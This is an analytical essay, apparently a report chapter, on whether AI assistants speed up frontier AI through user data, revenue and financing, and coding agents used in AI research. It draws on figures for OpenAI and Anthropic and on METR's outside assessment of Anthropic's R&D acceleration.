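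Dong and colleagues apply the idea to workplaces. They argue that most of what experts know about their work never appears in public because it stays in private files and daily decisions. They suggest that corrections from such work could eventually matter more than pretraining on public text. Their own results come from a small model that completes code and are far too limited to show this.

By late 2026, assistants that learn continually were still mainly a subject of research. In *Agent Gym* (2026), Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google Cloud describe commercial agents as "frozen at deployment time" while the rules and unusual cases they face keep changing. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) gives two reasons for not updating models continually. Retraining a large model after every session costs far too much, and training it on a few recent interactions tends to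 damage its general abilities.

Researchers are therefore trying two routes, which *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) expresses in one equation. Let θ be the model's parameters, s its stored notes and other memory, and e its latest experience. Learning is then a procedure U that updates the first two:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

If the parameters stay fixed, only s changes. For example, the agent might write down that a customer wants invoices in euros and read the note before its next task. *Learning on the Job* (2026) reports that agents can learn this way from just the feedback they receive in their ordinary work. The method takes little compute and is easy to reverse. But a note in one company's files helps no one else unless the developer shares it. This kind of memory therefore makes an assistant more useful to its owner without necessarily improving the next model, and it may contribute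 more to diffusion than to capability.

Pooling what agents learn through the model's parameters is harder. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a research system that collects an agent's attempts during live use, trains on them in the background and loads the new parameters while the service is running. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares learning through memory with learning through parameters, and suggests that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can teach agents to use their memories better. Cursor's five-hour cycle is a commercial example of pooled learning, because one programmer's reaction can change the model that everyone else uses later that day. Its measured gains so far are a few per cent, and programming is a field where users can check the work unusually well.

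Customers would also have to agree to let developers train on their data. The private knowledge that makes workplace data valuable is often what a firm least wants its competitors' assistants to learn. Dong and colleagues accept that a developer must remove personal details and protect confidential methods before training on live sessions. The more thoroughly it does so, the less useful data it may have left to pool across customers.

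## Whether revenue from assistants pays for frontier systems

The text people type into assistants has so far improved particular products more than frontier models. Revenue from assistants could matter more, because a developer can spend it on any kind of research. For that revenue to speed up frontier AI, people or firms must pay for assistants, investors and lenders must respond to the income by adding more money, and the developer must use the total to buy or rent chips and train a better model than it otherwise could have.

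### ChatGPT as a financial event

OpenAI had been selling access to language models for more than two years when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. You and Bye cite reported revenue of $28 million for all of 2022, including ChatGPT's first month. During 2023, OpenAI's run rate (recent revenue scaled to a full year) reached $1 billion.

The technology had changed much less than the sales. The first version of ChatGPT used a model from the GPT-3.5 series that OpenAI had finished training early in 2022, and software developers could already pay to use similar models. ChatGPT put one on a free web page where anybody could talk to it. GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and gave people a better reason to pay, so the chat product doesn't explain the whole increase in sales.

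Spending on chips soon rose too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) credits the popularity of ChatGPT and its rivals with starting an investment boom, and notes that Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023. Growth then steadied. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies have quadrupled their capital spending since GPT-4's release.

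OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT launched, so money from Microsoft and other investors paid for the model, not revenue from assistants. Demonstrations of GPT-4 would probably have attracted a lot of investment even without ChatGPT. ChatGPT probably brought the investment boom forward, but we can't tell from sales figures whether it did so by months or by years.

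### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

The table gives run rates in billions of dollars. OpenAI's figures for the start of 2025 and 2026 are the combined total minus Anthropic's.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | – | – | 2.1 | Estimate by You and Bye |
| Start of 2025 | 5.5 | 1 | 6.5 | Estimate by You and Bye |
| Start of 2026 | 21 | 9 | 30 | Same, but OpenAI's finance chief has stated more than 20 |
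| July–August 2026 | Over 40 | 65 | 105 | Press reports; Anthropic's figure rests on one unnamed source |

Daily Sabah reports that Anthropic's share prospectus shows booked revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is about half the run rate at the end of that year because sales were growing so fast. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure that Mowshowitz quotes. That is an annual rate of $67 billion, so the unnamed source seems to have been about right.

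When a customer buys through a cloud company, OpenAI records only its own share of the payment as revenue, while Anthropic records the full price. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that cloud marketplaces brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that Anthropic's fees to partners rose by $2.7 billion from a year earlier. Since those fees were at least $2.7 billion, subtracting them from Anthropic's half-year revenue of $16.3 billion would leave at most about $13.6 billion.

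Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, soon after it released Claude Opus 4.5. You and Bye suggest that coding agents had become useful enough for many firms to start paying for them, much as chatbots had in 2022. They also think revenue would keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because more people would start using them.

### Who pays

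Most people who use assistants pay nothing. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) examined card payments by 174 million American consumers. Only 2.9 per cent of consumers paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini or xAI's Grok in April 2026, with 2.4 per cent paying for ChatGPT and 0.5 per cent for Claude. Nearly all of those who paid had plans that cost $30 a month or less.

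Many subscribers also leave within a year. The economists found yearly retention of 20 to 45 per cent, depending on the company, and more switching when a rival released a major model. Companies that sell consumer data report higher figures. In Earnest Analytics' *ChatGPT and Anthropic top paid AI Tools by retention*, 74 per cent of paying ChatGPT customers were still paying after nine months, which would be about 67 per cent after a year if they kept leaving at the same rate. YipitData found that 80 per cent of people who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of 2025 were still active six months later. Its sample included long-standing customers, who are less likely to leave than new ones, which may explain part of the gap.

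The card records may leave out some subscribers. If 2.4 per cent of about 270 million American adults paid OpenAI $20 a month, the company would earn about $1.6 billion a year. Yet Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions brought in about 60 per cent of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026, or roughly $13 billion a year. Many subscribers live in other countries, but the card records may also show people who subscribe through an iPhone only as Apple customers.

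Consumers supply only about 20 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. Most of the rest comes from businesses that pay for each token they use. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with the company, and about 250 spend $10 million or more. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers accounted for roughly a quarter of revenue in the nine months to September 2026, which would be about $8 billion. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, a group of existing customers was spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

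Much of this revenue comes from programming, according to the agency report in HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*, although it gives no exact share. An AI developer can evidently earn tens of billions of dollars a year while only one American consumer in 200 pays it directly. This weakens the case that frontier AI needs a popular chatbot. It is weaker evidence against a need for assistants in general, because coding assistants are also everyday products and some of Anthropic's largest customers may sell tools built on Claude to many programmers.

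### From revenue to investors and lenders

Customers have only recently begun to cover Anthropic's costs. Their payments covered 11 per cent of operating costs (revenue plus operating loss) in 2024, 36 per cent in 2025 and 96 per cent in the first half of 2026. These costs include shares given to employees, which use no cash, so the business brought in more cash than it spent in that half-year. Until 2026, investors paid for most of Anthropic's research, and customers contributed mainly by making the company look worth funding.

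Investors have since supplied far more than the company has used. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. In November 2026 it raised another $79 billion by selling 956 million new shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). It needs the money for chips it has already agreed to rent or buy. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) counts seven contracts worth $630 billion, of which 70 per cent is non-cancellable. Muppidi and Hirsch cite a total of up to $807 billion, which includes some agreements that Anthropic can end early.

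Lenders committed money even before most of the revenue arrived. In November 2025, Mint carried an article that found demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy". In the same month, Anthropic, with a run rate below $9 billion, announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan, much of it arranged before Anthropic's revenue jumped. The largest part, $34.5 billion for Google-designed chips called TPUs, works as follows:

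1. Investors lend to a company that exists only for this deal.
2. The company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments repay the loans with interest.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the chipmaker Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and it covers most remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt.

Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, and Google guarantees part of the rent. Broadcom and Google profit when people use more TPUs, so they have a reason to accept the risk.

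The interest rates give a rough idea of how much Broadcom's guarantee matters. Lenders charge 5.75 per cent on the $24 billion of debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost $660 million more each year, about 1 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace. That figure overstates the guarantee's value, because the lenders it protects are also first in line for repayment, which would lower their rate anyway. But the rate on the small unsupported part doesn't tell us whether lenders would have supplied the whole sum without Broadcom's support.

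Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computation for frontier AI. A further $63 billion deal that Broadcom announced in October 2026 supports this view. But The Information, a technology news site, calls capital the main bottleneck and quotes an estimate by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that one gigawatt of capacity can cost $50 billion. The cloud companies on the panel it describes, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, have to borrow to build. Both accounts may be right if money is plentiful for a leading developer with rich guarantors but scarcer for everyone else.

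This kind of borrowing depends on assistants even when the cash comes from a pension fund or a bank, because the lenders expect Anthropic to repay them from customer revenue. Federal Reserve staff likewise attribute the boom in data centres to current and expected demand for AI services (Carollo et al.). Without assistants to sell, developers could still offer investors the hope of a transformative system, but they would have no steady income to borrow against.

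### Money that owes little to assistants

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and own about a third of the world's AI computing power. Perhaps half of Meta's chips run the systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15 to 20 per cent of the AI chips in operation, and the five best-equipped frontier developers together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI. A large market for AI chips would therefore exist without chatbots, although some of the remaining chips run language models from smaller companies.

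Advertising money also reaches developers that have no advertising business. Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $20 billion more, while Amazon has invested about $18 billion. Much of this money returns to them, because Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $114.5 billion on Google's computing services and $110 billion on Amazon's. Critics call such deals circular. The deals can still speed up research by giving Anthropic access to chips, but they make it look as though more independent investors have judged the business sound than actually have.

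A rich company could have paid for the frontier systems of a few years ago without selling assistants. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion. It is less clear whether Google would have wanted to. Google had developed the transformer but did not release a chatbot like ChatGPT until after OpenAI did, so competition for users may have done as much as revenue to make it spend on frontier systems.

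Investors have also backed laboratories without a product. Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion, which could pay for many experiments. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said his company would spend $50 billion on computation in 2026, and $3 billion would cover only about three weeks of that. To reach OpenAI's scale, such a laboratory would need much cheaper methods or much more money from investors.

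Other sources of money may also run short as systems get more expensive. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output, and already takes most of the operating profits of the companies that spend the most. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to grow for a few years by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, world spending on AI would have to more than double each year for their computation to keep growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. Developers may therefore need revenue from customers to build a system that costs hundreds of billions of dollars, although they could largely do without it for GPT-4.

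### Customers and research on the same chips

OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its annualised revenue at those times was about $2 billion, $5.5 billion and $21 billion, or between $9 billion and $11 billion per gigawatt each time. This steady ratio would be expected if revenue paid for chips, but also if OpenAI were short of chips and its sales depended on how many customers it could serve.

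Demand has at times exceeded supply. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's paying customers were facing usage limits and outages. Developers order capacity so far ahead that they can end up with too much, which could ruin them, or too little, which drives users away. Subscriptions make planning harder because, as Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* explains, a subscriber who uses an assistant ten times as much as another costs the provider roughly ten times as much but pays the same $20. In response to the shortage, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of another for up to $15 billion a year, more than it had spent on all its computation in 2025.

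The shortage seems to have affected research less than customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 per cent of Anthropic's $8.95 billion computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use, and at most 7 per cent on free access to Claude. At most 27 per cent went on serving paying customers, down from as much as 44 per cent a year earlier. All this work uses the same chips, so Anthropic could have eased the shortage by moving more of them from research to customers. It evidently thought research was worth more, though the split may have changed from month to month.

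After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, Anthropic kept about 66 cents of every dollar of revenue, or $10.7 billion over the half-year. That was nearly twice the roughly $5.9 billion it spent on computation for research.

The spread of assistants may slow research more at laboratories that have no customers. The price of an hour on a rented AI chip rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause. A university or small company doing research must pay the higher price but gets none of the revenue from assistants.

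Even within research, little of the computation goes directly into a model that the public will use. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much computation released models had needed and what the chip time would have cost. The final training runs, which produced these models, took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computation in 2024. The share was 22.6 per cent at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. Most of the rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. If OpenAI's share also applied to Anthropic in 2026, final runs would make up about 6 per cent of Anthropic's total computing bill.

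A developer that lost revenue could therefore keep its largest training run and cut experiments instead. The next model might arrive on time, but the developer would have tested fewer ideas for the model after that.

### What a fall in revenue would do

A fall in demand could at first help research. Suppose Anthropic's customers halved their use of Claude while contracts obliged the company to keep paying for the same chips. Based on the division of computation in early 2026, the company could move about 13 per cent of the total to research, which would give research a fifth more computation than before.

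Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity. If revenue then fell to half its third-quarter pace, or about $34 billion a year, the company would be short by at least $69 billion a year before paying its staff. The roughly $211 billion from its mid-2026 reserves and the share sale would cover that gap for about three years at most. Lenders would probably react much sooner by refusing new deals or charging more. Dario Amodei has said that if he planned for tenfold yearly growth and got fivefold, "then you go bankrupt".

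A fall in revenue from assistants would be a good test of the causal claim if it had nothing to do with the quality of the models. A price war would come close to meeting that condition. Egan and colleagues find that consumers are very sensitive to price and see the main assistants as increasingly similar, so competition could cut revenue without reducing use. Developers would still collect user data, which would help separate the effect of money from the effect of data. But if one developer lost customers because its model had fallen behind, its weaker research could be the cause of the lost revenue.

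Researchers would then need to follow chip orders and spending on experiments for at least two years, since existing contracts would hide the early effects. They could compare OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, which can draw on advertising revenue. If all three kept expanding their research at the old pace, revenue from assistants would matter little. If only Google did, assistant revenue would determine which companies stay at the frontier but might not change how fast the frontier moves. A slowdown at all three would be the strongest evidence for the causal claim, provided there was no other reason for it, such as the security concerns that led Anthropic, according to its prospectus, to postpone training a powerful model.

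Slower revenue growth did not stop Anthropic from raising money. Its growth slowed from about 140 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 to about 45 per cent in the third, and AI shares fell in the months before its listing. Estimates of its value fell from as much as $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Investors still paid $83 a share, above the company's range of $70 to $78, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. However, no frontier developer has yet had to raise funds while its revenue was shrinking.

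## Coding assistants in AI research

Programming tools bring in much of Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic's engineers use the same tools to build its next models. A coding assistant can therefore speed up AI research directly, even before it earns any revenue. This feedback loop is also faster than the one in which revenue funds research, because a developer can use a better model to help build its successor almost as soon as training ends.

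### From autocomplete to agents

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, released a preview of its Copilot assistant in June 2021. Copilot suggested the next line or a short function as a programmer typed. It ran on Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on public code. In OpenAI's tests on short exercises that each asked for one function, Codex solved 28.8 per cent on the first attempt. With 100 attempts at each exercise, it produced at least one correct solution for 70.2 per cent. Copilot was useful to a programmer who could recognise a good suggestion, but it could not test its own work.

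After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, a programmer could describe a problem in ordinary words or paste in an error message and ask what it meant. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company's staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code between 2023 and 2025, copied the code into an editor, ran it and went back to the chatbot if something failed.

Agents took over that last step. An agent can run a program, read the error and try again without waiting for a person. Anthropic released a preview of its agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Early agents edited files. By 2026, agents could hand hours of work to other agents. In March 2024, Anthropic's best model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, its best model had about the same success rate on tasks that take a person 12 hours.

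Only agents seem to have changed how much code Anthropic produced. The number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed constant from 2021 to 2024, although many programmers elsewhere were adopting autocomplete and chatbots. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026. The earlier tools may have freed time that engineers then used to plan or to write better code, which a count of lines would miss.

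### What Anthropic measures

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before Claude Code. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code. In April, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a figure for his company similar to Anthropic's 80 per cent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*.

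The share of code written by AI is a poor guide to productivity. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* points out that nobody knows how to convert this share into a speed-up for engineers. An engineer who spends an hour instructing and correcting an assistant may end up with the same program they would have written themselves in that hour. The AI would then have written 100 per cent of the code without increasing the engineer's output.

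The typical Anthropic engineer did, however, merge eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value. If a fifth of the code did not come from Claude, that fifth would be 1.6 times as much as an engineer merged in 2024 (0.2 × 8), yet engineers are unlikely to be typing more than they used to. Anthropic says the code not attributed to Claude includes output from other automatic tools and some of Claude's work that its tracking misses.

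Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, examines what an eightfold rise in code could mean for research. He considers the case in which more code cannot make up for a lack of other work. If engineers spend half their time coding and each project needs a fixed amount of code, instantaneous coding would let them finish twice as many projects, so they would write only twice as much code. Eight times as much code would therefore mean at least four times as much code per project.

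Research gains more if additional code can partly replace other work. Suppose research output is proportional to √(code × other work). Eight times the code, with other work unchanged, then produces about 2.8 times the research (√8). This assumes that the new code is as useful as the old, but Anthropic's staff also use Claude for jobs they would previously have left undone.

Some of the new code helps customers more than research. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold in Anthropic's API, which other companies' programs use to access its models. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. A laboratory with no customers would have had much less reason to do it.

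Anthropic also asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The test is a fair comparison between models, but it does not mean that Anthropic can train its products 52 times faster. The speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and engineers have presumably removed most of the waste from the code for their largest training runs.

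It is harder to test whether Claude can choose what to work on. Anthropic's researchers found 129 moments in early 2026 when a colleague had taken a session with Claude in an unhelpful direction. They showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each model's suggestion with what the person had done. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a model from November 2025. But the researchers had picked these moments because the person's choice left room for improvement. In 127 other moments when the person had made a strong choice, the copy of Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

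Agents have also carried out a whole project on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the percentage closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

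Anthropic's latest measure is the share of all its AI research and development work that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes the work autonomously and people supervise only at a high level. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, the share rose from 1 per cent in March to 26 per cent in August. Campbell (2026) reported the August figure in September, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. The share does not measure how much faster research is going, because it would also rise if Claude took on many additional jobs that mattered little to the next model.

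### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in autumn 2025 that it aimed to have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it said it had succeeded. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition has no pass mark, such as a minimum success rate, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

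Researchers at OpenAI use agents heavily. In mid-August, the research organisation's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents had run for less time in total than the people had worked. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. But an agent may spend hours on a mistake, so running time is not the same as useful work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* similarly notes that 3.1 is the amount of work OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace.

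OpenAI also found that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An AI system judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to agents. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

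Researchers now post fewer questions in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical help, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. These everyday changes are some of the most persuasive evidence that coding agents help AI researchers. Agents seem to be good at fixing internal software that delays experiments, but they are less reliable at other work. GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

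Open-ended research is harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the projects' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to give a failure rate, though they show why a measure of completed engineering work can overstate how much research an agent has done.

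### What staff believe

Laboratories often ask their own staff how much AI helps. In an earlier Anthropic survey, employees said they used Claude in 60 per cent of their work and were 50 per cent more productive. By March 2026, the median estimate among 130 research staff was a fourfold gain in output with Mythos Preview. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model later estimated an average gain of about twelvefold, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

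Such estimates are weak evidence. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's use of a staff survey in a risk report and concluded that the survey provided little information (METR, 2026). METR criticised the sample size and the wording and level of detail of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately. METR's own survey of technical workers that month had a related problem, since respondents reported a much larger gain in speed than in the value of their work. Anthropic itself expects the true gain in March was somewhat below fourfold.

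Even an accurate figure for how much AI speeds up individuals would overstate the speed-up for the laboratory. Suppose staff work accounts for 55 per cent of the time needed to develop a model, and the rest goes on training runs and other waiting that AI does not shorten. If staff work becomes 12 times as fast, the total time falls to 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half of what it was, so the laboratory becomes only about twice as fast.

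### An outside assessment of Anthropic

METR later measured the progress of Anthropic's models directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

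METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. On this measure, Anthropic had made about as much progress in a year as in the previous two years. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

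The estimate depends on the choice of models and methods. Reasonable alternatives gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that it might have understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic might tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. The comparison period also includes many months when staff already had chatbots and early agents, so even an exact figure would measure only the change since then, not the total effect of AI assistance.

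METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of it, perhaps 80 per cent, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. If AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the earlier pace, progress without that contribution would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

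If growth in training computation did not speed up, other improvements must have sped up by more than the overall gain in capability did. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, growth in computation contributes nearly 60 per cent of the yearly gain in capability, and better algorithms contribute the rest. Suppose the same split applied to Anthropic before October 2025. If the total then rose from 1 to 1.9 while computation still added about 0.58, the contribution from algorithms must have risen from 0.42 to 1.32, roughly threefold. This rough estimate of the gain in research is well above the gain in benchmark scores and well below what staff reported.

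Progress at Anthropic can accelerate while the best public scores rise steadily, because the company's newest models are not public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the released models alone could fit an unchanged pace with a single jump at Mythos, but he thinks the unreleased models rule out that interpretation. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of about 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and Globaia attributes METR's higher figure mainly to the newer unreleased models.

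Anthropic had been more cautious in public. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), its public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. In a private version, Anthropic acknowledged that the factor could plausibly be above two, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 again found no sustained twofold acceleration, though Mowshowitz notes that it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. The gap between 1.97 and two is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, and matters mainly because Anthropic's safety rules attach consequences to a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already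 crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's conclusions, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks. In January, CSET's *When AI Builds AI* had reported that public evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". METR's assessment is a large improvement on that, but Anthropic still decided what the public could see.

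### Why the loop might lose speed

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI now helps to improve AI but expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential.

Lambert thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can run hundreds of experiments to lower a model's error on one test, but a lower error doesn't necessarily make the model more useful. The best researchers combine many improvements without letting one spoil another. He says most of the work in post-training goes into the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially into making gains without damaging the model's other abilities. He also recalls that automated machine learning caused excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, but never changed his job.

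He also expects each additional agent to help less. A researcher gains a lot by moving from hand-written code to three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. Copies of the same model tend to produce similar ideas, so adding copies leads to more repetition. The third limit is that people will still compete for computing power and decide which expensive experiments to fund.

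METR has so far seen no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop progress from speeding up further, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of several of them. Lambert predicted a year or more of rapid progress while laboratories made the easiest improvements, and his argument is about what happens afterward, so a single doubling does not refute it. METR also found that AI was still mainly assisting human researchers, so agents have not yet had to make the decisions that Lambert thinks they will handle badly.

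### Models that only staff can use

A model can help its developer's researchers long before the public gets it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it in March 2023, and METR's assessment includes an Anthropic model from 2022 that the company never released. Several more recent cases involve models that were already doing substantial research work:

- Staff at Anthropic were using Mythos Preview by March 2026, when the company asked them how much it helped. Anthropic then offered it to selected organisations that needed to find security flaws in their software, before making any model of that class generally available.
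- Anthropic finished training three further models between July and October 2026, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. All three were still unreleased when METR published its assessment in November. According to The Indian Express, unreleased models of this kind were behind the acceleration and the largest productivity gains that staff reported.
- In November 2026, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the model had found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing.

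GPT-6 Cyber shows that a developer can finish and sell a model without offering it to everyone, but it is not evidence about AI research. The other two cases are more informative. Most of the acceleration that METR measured happened while the public was using older models, so the newest models could speed up research without public users.

Security concerns can also restrict internal use. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and required staff to run it only in more secure research environments. In the training work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59 per cent in the following week. But researchers moved freed chips to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. Restricting one powerful model may therefore slow research as a whole less than it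 slows work on that model.

### What customers add

Customers' largest contribution to this channel is probably money. They pay for much of the computation that the developer uses to train a coding agent, and for the chips its staff use to run thousands of copies of the agent. Customers also compete with research for chips. Mint's *The AI price war is heating up* attributes Anthropic's outages in spring 2026 to demand for Claude Code.

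Customers also find faults. Anthropic's study of Claude Code covered about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, many more people than any laboratory employs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses millions of interactions with agents to examine, among other things, how much independence people allow them and how this changes as users gain experience. Cursor goes further and trains its agent on programmers' reactions.

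Failures in a public product can improve the tools that researchers use. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change to its code. The company tested this reviewer on the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website and found that it would have caught about a third of them. Without a public chatbot, Anthropic would have had far fewer such incidents to use in the test.

It is much less clear that research agents need so many testers. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers that used agents as heavily as OpenAI does would generate about 25,000 hours of agent work every working day (1,000 × 3.1 × 8). Its staff would find most common faults quickly, and their requests would be closer to what AI research needs than a customer's request for an online shop. Claude Code began as a tool that Anthropic's engineers used internally before its public preview. Customer demand may have encouraged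 Anthropic to concentrate on programming, but a laboratory that wanted to speed up its own research would have had a strong reason to do the same.

Sales may also matter because rival laboratories can buy the tools. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates a "reproduction number", similar to the number of people whom one patient infects:

R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability raises research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that remains after testing and other obstacles, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. As with the loops in the growth models, improvements build on one another if R is above one and fade if it is below one.

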